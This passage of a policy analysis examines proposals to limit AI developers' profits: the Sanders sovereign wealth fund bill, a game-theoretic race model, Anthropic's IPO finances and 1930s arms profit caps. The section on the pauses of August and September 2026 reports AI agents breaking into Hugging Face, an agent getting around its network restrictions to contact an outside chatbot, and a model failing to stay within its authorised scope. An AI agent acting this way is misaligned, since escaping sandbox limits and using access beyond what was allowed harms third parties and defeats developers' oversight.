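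Revenue is also easier to locate than profit. A corporate group can move profit abroad by selling the rights to its model at a low price to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Suppose the rights bring in $30 billion a year and the subsidiary pays the American parent only $5 billion, so the other $25 billion appears as foreign profit. If the foreign tax rate is 15 percent and the American excess profits rate is 80 percent, the group saves $16.25 billion a year, unless the United States also taxes the subsidiary's profit. Tax authorities require related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, but developers rarely sell their best models outright to unrelated companies, so the authorities have few prices for comparison. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, which is still 65 percentage points below the American rate in this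 example.

A tax paid in shares of the parent company largely prevents a group from avoiding tax through its choice of where to report profits, since the shares give a claim on the whole group's profits. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, traces the Sanders bill to a proposal for such a tax by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who argue that it would stop companies from reporting large profits to their shareholders and none to the tax authorities.

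### How the Sanders bill would divide a company

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would tax a company half its stock if it took in more than $200 million in a year from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust the computing threshold every year. The tax would not phase in gradually, so a company with AI sales of $201 million would owe the full half.

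The company would pay by issuing new shares to a public fund. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The fund would receive as many shares of each class as already existed, so if a founder held special shares with ten votes each, the fund would get the same number of those.

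The company would have to issue a matching share to the fund whenever it issued another share, including to employees, even though Sanders calls the tax one-time. This would make selling shares expensive for the existing private owners. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion after the first payment and sells new shares for $10 billion in cash. It is then worth $110 billion, and the fund must still own half, or $55 billion. The new investors want $10 billion of shares, which leaves $45 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $50 billion before. That $5 billion loss would give them a strong reason to prefer that the company borrow instead.

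A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. They could not own shares in the companies or work for them for five years after leaving. The commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. With half the votes, the commission could block any resolution that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

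The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even when it reduced the other shareholders' returns, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value, less running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. The bill authorises this spending, but Congress would still have to vote for it. The fund would never have to sell shares to make a payment, and it could not rescue a failing company.

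Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. The separated AI company could not lend to, own shares in, share directors with or enter a joint venture with a non-AI company, and no non-AI company could own it. Google, for example, would have only 90 days to separate its AI models and data centres from the advertising business that pays for much of them.

A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent of its stock instead of 50. The bill would also keep taxing a company that moved its legal home abroad but was still largely run from the United States or owned by the same shareholders, unless it had substantial business in its new country.

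### Is the fund worth $7 trillion?

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value from current company valuations and calculates that a 5 percent payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* wrongly gives the payment as monthly instead of yearly.

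A fund that owned half of the companies would be worth the estimated $7 trillion only if the companies were worth $14 trillion. When Sanders introduced the bill, Anthropic's latest valuation was $965 billion, according to the Associated Press, and OpenAI's was $852 billion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in new funding at US$1.4 trillion value*. Half of the two companies was therefore worth about $0.9 trillion. At Anthropic's November valuation of about $1.5 trillion and the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September, half would be worth $1.45 trillion, about a fifth of the $7 trillion.

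Most of the money therefore has to come from other companies. Reason notes that the bill would cover Nvidia, Dell, Tesla and Waymo. Nvidia was worth almost $5 trillion in October 2025. Together with the higher figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, that makes about $8 trillion, so the AI businesses of companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to account for much of the remaining $6 trillion. These businesses have no separate share price, and Sanders's office published no breakdown. The estimate is plausible only because the bill defines an AI business broadly.

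It also assumes that the tax would not change what the companies are worth. Investors value them partly on future profits, and the fund's directors could put other goals ahead of those profits. If the total value fell by 30 percent, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion and the yearly payment would be about $720 a person.

The payout is the weakest part of the plan. Sanders told Roll Call that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. The fund would own the same kinds of shares as the other shareholders, who would together receive as much in dividends as the fund. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would therefore have to distribute $700 billion a year. In August 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $40 billion, before costs.

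Avi-Yonah points out that a fund without dividends can raise money only by selling its shares, which would eventually run out. The bill bars payments that would force such sales. Unless the companies became far more profitable, Americans would own a very valuable fund that paid them little.

### Objections to the bill

If Congress came to rely on the fund for health care or housing, a fall in AI share prices would leave those programmes short. Sanders argues that the public could not lose money even if the shares collapsed, because the government would have paid nothing for them, but this is true only of the purchase price. Payments from a public fund can also vary widely. Alaska's fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, paid $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's findings.

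Reason calls the transfer an outright seizure of property. The bill's rationale is that AI gets its value from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, which companies used without permission or payment. This is a reasonable argument for compensation, but it does not match the bill's terms well. Only Americans would receive payments, although people all over the world produced the training data. Nvidia and Dell, which mainly sell equipment, would also lose half their AI businesses.

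The economist Dean Baker describes the corporate tax as a partnership in which the government takes 21 percent of a company's profit and bears part of its losses through later deductions. Seen this way, the seizure looks less unusual. Avi-Yonah reports that Baker would let companies give the government the same percentage of their stock instead of paying the tax. The Sanders bill, however, would take its stake on top of the existing tax. If a company paid 21 percent of its profit in tax and distributed the rest, the fund would get half of the remaining 79 percent, and the public's total share would be 60.5 percent.

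The courts would have to decide whether the bill is constitutional. The bill calls the levy an excise tax on AI activity, which matters because the Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax among the states by population, and that would be unworkable here. Shareholders would argue that a charge of half the stock is really a direct tax on property, or a taking that requires compensation.

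Sanders cites Alaska's and Norway's funds as precedents. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that those funds hold revenue from resources the governments already owned or controlled. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that DeHaven also thinks the federal government could not stay neutral if it owned part of the AI companies, because it buys from them, taxes them and investigates them, and may prosecute or subsidise them.

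The bill's defenders can point to the commissioners' fixed terms, the conflict-of-interest rules and the published votes, which are better protections than exist when an administration negotiates a stake privately. But these protections address corruption by individual commissioners more than the government's own conflict of interest, since Congress would be spending the dividends while writing the rules for the companies that pay them. Avi-Yonah also sees a political danger for the government, because voters might blame it for harm done by a company it partly owned.

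The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* warns that companies with the same large shareholder would stop competing. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate rivals, but this rule would be hard to follow. If the commission voted for the same limits on replacing workers at every company, as Sanders wants, the companies would also compete less on labour costs.

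Avi-Yonah would give the government more control. He favours a golden share, a special share with decisive votes on certain matters, and thinks governments may eventually have to treat the largest AI companies as public utilities. Regulators typically let a utility charge enough to cover its approved costs and a fixed return on its capital. A company with $20 billion of costs, $40 billion of capital and a permitted return of 9 percent could collect $23.6 billion in revenue. This limits profit without the government taking any shares, but regulators would again have to check costs and capital that the company has reason to inflate. They would also have to decide how quickly to write off the cost of a frontier model, which may be replaced within months, whereas a power station stays in use for decades.

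### Smaller stakes

In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). The companies and the administration have discussed much smaller amounts. In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to a report cited by Fortune (2026), Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, and the talks concerned companies voluntarily giving the government shares, perhaps to pay dividends to households. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has instead suggested that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers.

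In July, reports said OpenAI had discussed a 5 percent government stake, while a source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. If OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion. A yearly payout of 5 percent on that stake would be $3.5 billion, or about $10 for each American. At the same payout rate, the public's half of OpenAI under the Sanders bill would pay each American about $103. Sanders dismissed such offers as an attempt to "buy off the public". A small voluntary stake would give the public some of the gain but would not limit private investors' earnings.

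Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the leading AI labs but might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reported. By late October, his administration had announced 43 deals for shares or rights to shares in other companies, worth around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest in computer chips was an $8.9 billion purchase of 9.9 percent of Intel, which gave the government no seat on the board. That stake was once worth as much as $61 billion, but fell to roughly $41 billion when the share price dropped.

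The government paid for its Intel shares, whereas AI companies would issue shares to the Sanders fund for nothing. The income from the government's existing stakes also doesn't go into a special fund. Schena writes that it goes back to the government without any defined purpose, so a stake in OpenAI on the same terms would not guarantee households anything.

### Public production

A government can also restrain private profit by making the product itself. Besides setting a 10 percent profit ceiling, the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 required the Navy to build the first ship of each category, and every second one after that, in a government yard, though the president could make exceptions. Congress had applied a similar rule to cruisers in 1929.

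The rule gave officials their own record of what a warship cost, which they could compare with a private builder's price, as the Nye Committee did for cruisers. It also kept a second supplier in business in case private bids were too high. The comparison was never exact, because a navy yard paid no taxes or dividends and the government financed its docks and machinery separately.

A public AI laboratory could provide a similar check by training its own models and publishing the cost. Officials would find these costs harder to compare than those of two cruisers built to the same plans, because AI models differ in their design, training data and abilities. Knowing the cost would also do little to lower prices unless customers could use the public model instead.

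France went much further in 1936, when Léon Blum's left-wing government passed a law on 11 August that let it take over makers of war material in return for compensation. The government took over only part of the industry, including Renault's tank works at Issy-les-Moulineaux. It combined most of the aircraft factories into regional companies in which the state held a majority, but left most engine makers in private hands. Some former owners stayed on as managers, including the aircraft designer Marcel Bloch. On aircraft, the French government made the opposite choice from the Nye Committee's majority.

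French aircraft production fell in 1937, during the reorganisation, and then rose sharply by 1939. Neither change is good evidence about the effects of public ownership, because the factories were also switching to new types of aircraft in 1937, and the later increase followed a huge rise in orders and spending on new machinery.

The most detailed recent proposal for public AI production applies only if private production fails. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that the two companies might never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train and soon out of date, and open-weight and Chinese competitors give away similar models a few months later. If the companies collapse, they propose that the government turn the research divisions into national laboratories,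 and that local or regional public bodies run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries.

The United States has long experience with national laboratories, and Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs. But the plan would make it hard to keep the employees who make the companies valuable. Schneier and Sanders accept that employees could leave for better-paid jobs, and Google or a foreign laboratory might still be hiring after a collapse at OpenAI and Anthropic. Taxpayers would also take over the cost of training new models. Schneier and Sanders would reduce that cost by ending the race in which companies duplicate each other's training runs, and they note that Congress already oversees about $200 billion of research and development spending.

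Investors have not rejected either company so far, and Anthropic successfully sold shares three months after the essay appeared. Buying Anthropic at its November valuation would cost the government about $1.5 trillion, before any premium. Waiting for the company to collapse would be far cheaper, but its owners would keep all the profits for as long as it succeeded.

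## Whether limiting profits would make AI safer

The safety argument for limiting profits is that the prospect of profit leads developers to release models sooner, and test them less, than the public would want, so developers with less to gain would wait longer and test more. The prospect of profit may well make developers rush, but a limit would not slow them if it applied only to profits far above those they were seeking.

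The fairness argument for limiting profits does not depend on whether the limits would make AI safer. People whose writing trained the models, or who bear the risk of a catastrophe without having agreed to it, may deserve part of the gains even if sharing them never delays a release.

### A race between two developers

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the causal claim mathematically. In the model, two rivals compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. The figures below are invented.

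| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Value of the prize if the AI is safe | $50 billion |
| *S* | Follower's share of the prize | 0 |
| *π* | Chance that the AI is safe | 80% |
| *D* | Loss to each rival if it is unsafe | $200 billion |
| *I* | Leader's cost of deploying | $10 billion |

The rivals can expect:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

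In the example, the leader expects to gain $40 billion from the prize and lose $40 billion to catastrophe, and it pays $10 billion to deploy, so on average it loses $10 billion. The follower loses $40 billion on average, because a catastrophe hits both rivals and the follower has no prize to offset the loss. Each rival would therefore rather deploy at a loss than let the other go first, even though neither would lose anything if both held back.

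A rival prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

which is $12.5 billion here. The catastrophe is missing from this formula because it costs the leader and the follower the same. But the leader breaks even only when the prize reaches

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

or $62.5 billion. Between $12.5 billion and $62.5 billion, the rivals race to deploy an AI that they expect to lose money on. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* doubles to $400 billion, the race still starts at $12.5 billion, but the break-even point rises to $112.5 billion. A worse catastrophe widens the range without making anyone more cautious.

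A planner who cared about both rivals would count the loss from a catastrophe twice, once for each rival, and would wait until the prize was worth $112.5 billion in the original example. A planner who also counted the losses of everyone outside the race would wait even longer.

In Tan's model, waiting helps because safety research makes the AI safer over time, with diminishing returns. If two years of research give an 80 percent chance of safety, a third year raises it to about 91 percent. The planner's threshold then falls from $112.5 billion to about $50 billion, so an AI that was far too dangerous to deploy after two years would be roughly worth deploying after the third.

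The table shows what happens if the leader has to share the prize with the follower.

| Follower's share | Race starts at | Leader breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12.5 billion | $62.5 billion |
| 25% | $25 billion | $83.3 billion |
| 40% | $62.5 billion | $104.2 billion |
| 44.4% | $112.5 billion | $112.5 billion |
| 50% | never | $125 billion |

At 44.4 percent the dangerous range disappears, and the leader deploys exactly when the planner would. With an equal split, both rivals get the same prize but only the leader pays the $10 billion, so neither gains by going first. But each may then wait for the other even when the AI is worth deploying. Tan accepts this because the loss from a delay is finite, while the loss from a catastrophe might be unlimited.

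### Paying the public instead of the rival

Most proposed limits on AI profits would send the money to the public, which would weaken the incentive to race less than giving it to the follower. Either transfer makes winning less attractive to the leader, but only a transfer to the follower also makes losing less painful. In the example, a 50 percent levy on the prize would raise the point at which the race starts from $12.5 billion to $25 billion. To reach the planner's threshold, the levy would have to take 89 percent, twice the share that would have to go to the follower.

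That levy ignores the leader's costs. An ordinary profits tax lets a company deduct them, and if the government also bears its share of any losses, the tax does not affect the timing. With a 50 percent tax, the company keeps half of the expected prize and bears half of the cost, so it expects a profit whenever it would have without the tax, and the race still starts at $12.5 billion. Economists like such taxes because they raise money without discouraging worthwhile projects, but that also makes them useless for slowing a race. A public stake has much the same financial effect, although publicly appointed directors could vote for a delay.

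A cap on investors' returns would usually have no effect in this model either. The race starts when the prize is worth only 1.25 times the cost of deploying, so a cap like OpenAI's original 100 times would be far too high to matter. A cap below 1.25 times would prevent the race only by making the project not worth funding. But real investors put in money years before deployment, and the hope of an enormous return may persuade them to pay for the largest training runs. A cap could slow development by reducing that funding, which is a different mechanism from Tan's.

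Tan suggests a windfall clause as a way to share the prize. But the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues designed gives money to the public rather than the losing developer, and only from extremely high profits. The model therefore supports this clause much less than Tan implies.

Tan proposes an alternative that works more like a licence with a deposit than a limit on profit. The leader would post collateral before deployment and forfeit it by deploying without independent safety certification. In Tan's formula, the prospect of losing $50 billion if the AI proves unsafe has the same effect as the 50 percent levy. Matching the planner's threshold would take $400 billion, twice the loss to each rival. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but even a smaller deposit would raise the threshold.

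### What the model assumes

The catastrophe drops out of the calculation only because each rival assumes the other will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the rivals choose whether to race at all. There, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. The main difference between the two models is whether developers can still expect restraint from each other.

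With more than two rivals, the catastrophe still does not affect the calculation, but sharing costs the winner more. An equal split among five developers would leave the winner a fifth of the prize. American companies that agreed to pool their profits would also probably break antitrust law, so Congress would have to make an exception for them.

The losers must also trust the winner to pay. Tan assumes that the winner gains overwhelming economic and military power. A winner that powerful could ignore its promise, and no court could make it pay. In the model, sharing is therefore most necessary when it would be hardest to enforce. Sharing is more plausible if the winner gains only a large commercial lead and remains subject to ordinary law.

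For profit limits to make AI safer, money also has to be the reason developers race. Tan relaxes this assumption by letting each developer believe that it is the safer one. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. Letting the rival go first then adds a 10 percent chance of losing $200 billion, an expected loss of $20 billion. Deploying costs $10 billion, so the developer would race even if the prize were worth nothing, and splitting the prize equally would not stop it.

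Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have justified competing at the frontier in roughly this way. People who stand to become very rich have a reason to offer this justification even if they don't believe it. But if these leaders do believe it, a profit limit would not remove their main motive for competing, or the desire to be first for its own sake.

Tan's players are formally states, most obviously the United States and China. A tax on American companies does not make a government less eager to win. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump accepted a line of contact for AI incidents but rejected broader cooperation, arguing that a country in the lead should not open its work to the other, according to Common Dreams.

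### Commercial pressure at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Tan's model predicts this behaviour, which here came from a company that presents itself as unusually careful. But the change is better evidence that competition causes haste than that profit does, because a nonprofit that wanted to stay at the frontier might have done the same.

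The draft prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, which Reuters reviewed in September, links the pace of releases to revenue more directly. New models bring in customers and revenue, so Anthropic needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that the company called the returns on safety work unclear and gave no figure for its spending. Anthropic had said separately that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

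The public version of Anthropic's prospectus, dated 26 October, still warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such warnings are not proof of reckless behaviour, because companies list every conceivable danger in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But a revised version stated that the company's success depends in large part on continuing to build the most capable models (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), which gives it a commercial reason to continue even when its own researchers would prefer to stop.

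Common Dreams argued in October that Anthropic's public offering should wait until Congress had passed a licensing law. It said the company had committed at least $518 billion to computing, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, and that these bills, combined with quarterly pressure from public shareholders, would give it a strong reason not to pause. Pension and index funds would also own the shares, giving millions of households a financial interest in opposing a slowdown. It also called for any licence to include a power to pause training or deployment regardless of any computing contract.

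Reuters took those figures from the confidential draft and reported them on 29 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Reuters described the 80 percent as spending that Anthropic could not cancel or would have to pay even if it did not use the capacity. The public prospectus left the total blank, and MarketWatch estimated it at up to $807 billion, including conditional deals.

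Anthropic filled in the blank on 2 November, reporting obligations of $895.4 billion plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. These totals use a different basis from the $518 billion, so applying the 80 percent to them would be wrong.

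Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If a rival releases a better model during a pause, Anthropic could lose revenue and still owe the same compute bills.

These totals overstate the financial pressure against a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic owed $69.8 billion within 12 months and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Two weeks without sales would have cost it $2.6 billion, about 2 percent of its cash and short-term investments. A pause in training would not stop sales of existing models. Anthropic could therefore afford a short pause, but a long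 one that let rivals overtake it would cost much more.

Limiting profit would not reduce these bills. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so a tax on operating profit would have collected nothing. A company in that position needs revenue to pay its suppliers, whether or not any future profits are limited.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, and trading began the next day. The company went ahead despite the prospect of stricter regulation from the next Congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. OpenAI does not plan to sell shares to the public until next year, so a law requiring a licence before such a sale could still apply to its offering.

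New shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic's leaders therefore have more freedom than most executives to accept lower profits. But they also own a great deal of stock, and a falling share price makes it harder for the company to raise money and pay employees in shares.

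Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety in the filing, perhaps to sound like a normal business to investors.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Developers with a great deal to gain have still stopped work voluntarily. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI put the training that prepares its latest models for deployment on hold for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

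On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic disclosed in its public prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

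Delaying a flagship product is expensive, and OpenAI was looking for investors at the time. These decisions are strong evidence that companies do not always put the next release first, but weaker evidence that money does not matter. A developer whose agents attack another company may face lawsuits, lose corporate customers and provoke new laws, so a pause can be the profitable choice. Most of the pauses also followed incidents. The shelved release is the better counterexample, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before customers had the model.

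The pauses also count against Tan's prediction that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not decisively change the race unless it led to new liability or profit-sharing rules. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without either. But OpenAI restarted its largest run within weeks and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so although the July attack delayed the race, it is less clear that it changed it.

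OpenAI's history offers a rough test of profit caps. The company had a cap from 2019 until October 2025. In May 2024, it disbanded the team that worked on controlling highly capable AI, and Tan cites researchers who resigned because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. The pauses came after the cap was removed. This history doesn't support the case for caps, but it also doesn't show that removing the cap made OpenAI more careful. A cap of 100 times investment was probably too high to affect anyone's behaviour, and the models of 2026 were far more dangerous.

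### How less profit could increase the danger

A developer with less money may spend less on safety, including protection against theft. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that $5.93 billion was for safety, safety work used about $360 million of computing. Cutting the $5.93 billion evenly by a fifth would take about $70 million from safety and $1.1 billion from everything else.

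Such a cut in research spending might still reduce the danger, because it would also slow the growth of the models' abilities. The result would be worse if the company cut only safety research and protected the research that brings in customers. A profit limit would therefore need to come with a minimum safety standard, which a licence can impose.

A high tax on excess profits could instead encourage companies to spend more, because it makes deductible spending cheaper for their owners, as the wartime taxes did. At a rate of 80 percent, $100 million of safety research would cost the owners only $20 million after tax, but so would $100 million spent on a larger training run. Congress could give safety research a more generous deduction, but officials would then have to decide which research qualified, and companies would relabel as much of their other research as they could.

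A developer's sources of income may matter as much to safety as the amount it earns. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats rushed releases as only one way commercial incentives affect security. Businesses and government agencies tend to avoid risk, so selling to them rewards a developer for reliable models. Consumers often cannot judge how safe a model is, and some of the harm from an unsafe one falls on other people. A developer's internal use of its models is the hardest for outsiders to see, because no customer is involved.

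On this view, a profit ceiling that covered only government contracts, like the one in 1934, could be harmful because it would make the government a less attractive customer and might push developers towards consumers, who demand less safety. It would also not cover a model that a company used only for its own research, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. CNAS instead recommends changing what is profitable, through disclosure rules, clear liability, insurance and the government's own purchasing. A company that pays higher premiums after an incident has a reason to prevent the next one, whether or not anyone limits its total profit.

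A profit limit could also help rivals that are not subject to it. If American developers had less money for chips and staff, foreign competitors might catch up, and they might take fewer precautions. CNAS says that trying to stay ahead of China can lead developers to neglect safety, but that stopping American work until every safety problem is solved could weaken the country's position. The effect of a profit limit would depend on its size. A modest tax would be unlikely to end the lead of a company that can raise $81 billion in one share sale.

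The United States could reduce the unfairness by applying the same tax to foreign companies' American sales. The tax would not affect a foreign developer that gives away its models, because such a developer makes no profit from them.

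## Where the comparison with arms makers holds and fails

The 1934 limit on arms makers' profits worked through contracts. Cruisers had no private buyers, so Congress could attach a profit ceiling to the Navy's order, and a shipyard had to accept it or give up the work. A frontier AI developer that dislikes the government's terms can sell to other customers.

### The buyer

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security work, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every 26 hours.

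Nearly all of the rest came from civil customers. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported that these customers included more than half of the Fortune 500.

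A profit ceiling on government work would therefore recover very little. If Anthropic had made a 40 percent profit on its $200 million Pentagon contract, it would have earned $80 million. Under a ceiling of 10 percent of price, it would have kept $20 million and the government would have recovered $60 million. That is less than 0.2 percent of the company's revenue of roughly $35 billion in the year to September 2026.

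Contract limits would matter much more to defence specialists. Palantir, which sells data and battlefield software, had $809 million in revenue from the US government in the three months to June 2026. The Army can order up to $10 billion from Palantir under one agreement and up to $20 billion from Anduril, which makes drones and weapons systems, under another, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). The Army has not promised to spend either amount, and Anduril's president said his company's deal had "no money attached to it". But the government could write profit terms into the orders it does place, as it did with the shipyards.

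Some AI contracts also deserve the scrutiny that GAO wanted in 1981 for contracts negotiated without competition. Under the Pentagon's Tradewinds programme, a company submits a video of up to five minutes. If a panel accepts it, military buyers can skip many of the usual competition rules. A defence official said some awards took less than a week. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take part, though none has confirmed winning its current contract this way, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026).

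### The profit

New York Shipbuilding reported a profit of 36.9 percent on the cruiser *Chester*, whereas Anthropic usually reports an operating loss. The table applies a profit ceiling of 10 percent of price to Anthropic's whole business, as if every sale were a Navy contract. The figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*; the January to March figures are the half-year results minus the second quarter's.

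| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating result | Profit allowed | Excess to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | −8.1 | 0.5 | none |
| January to March 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 0.5 | none |
| April to June 2026 | 11.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | none |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | 1.7 | none |

Anthropic made an operating profit only in the second quarter of 2026, and at 8.4 percent of revenue, that profit was below the ceiling. In the third quarter it could have earned another $2.26 billion without owing anything, enough to offset its $0.57 billion loss and reach the permitted profit of $1.70 billion.

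The result depends heavily on what counts as a cost. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity that it had bought on short, expensive terms, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. If officials excluded those charges and the cost of paying staff in shares, the quarter would show a profit of $2.5 billion, and the company would owe $0.8 billion. The same difficulty arose when shipyards divided their overheads between merchant ships and warships.

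Anthropic's prices have also been falling. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The shipbuilders of 1933 could raise their prices because they faced little real competition. As long as several AI developers compete, their customers have less need for a profit limit than the Navy did, but that would change if one developer pulled far ahead.

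The owners have gained far more than the operating results suggest. The co-founders made fortunes, and Amazon and Google each held shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, The Tech Portal reports. The first trade was 34 percent above that price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The rise added about $50 billion to the founders' wealth on paper.

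This rise in value increased Anthropic's reported loss because the company had raised money by issuing notes that can convert into shares. The notes became a larger liability, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from revaluing these notes and similar instruments. A tax on net profit would have collected nothing, even though the shareholders were becoming much richer.

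Mowshowitz considers Anthropic profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year. It also still held about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public or had to publish accounts in this detail, so its position may differ. But for Anthropic at least, the old ceiling on profits would miss the gain, which is in the value of the shares. A government that wants part of that gain would have to tax the shares, tax the owners when they sell, or take a stake in the company.

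### The product

A government can count rifles, and an export licence records where each shipment went. The numbers that make up an AI model, its parameters, are much harder to track. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

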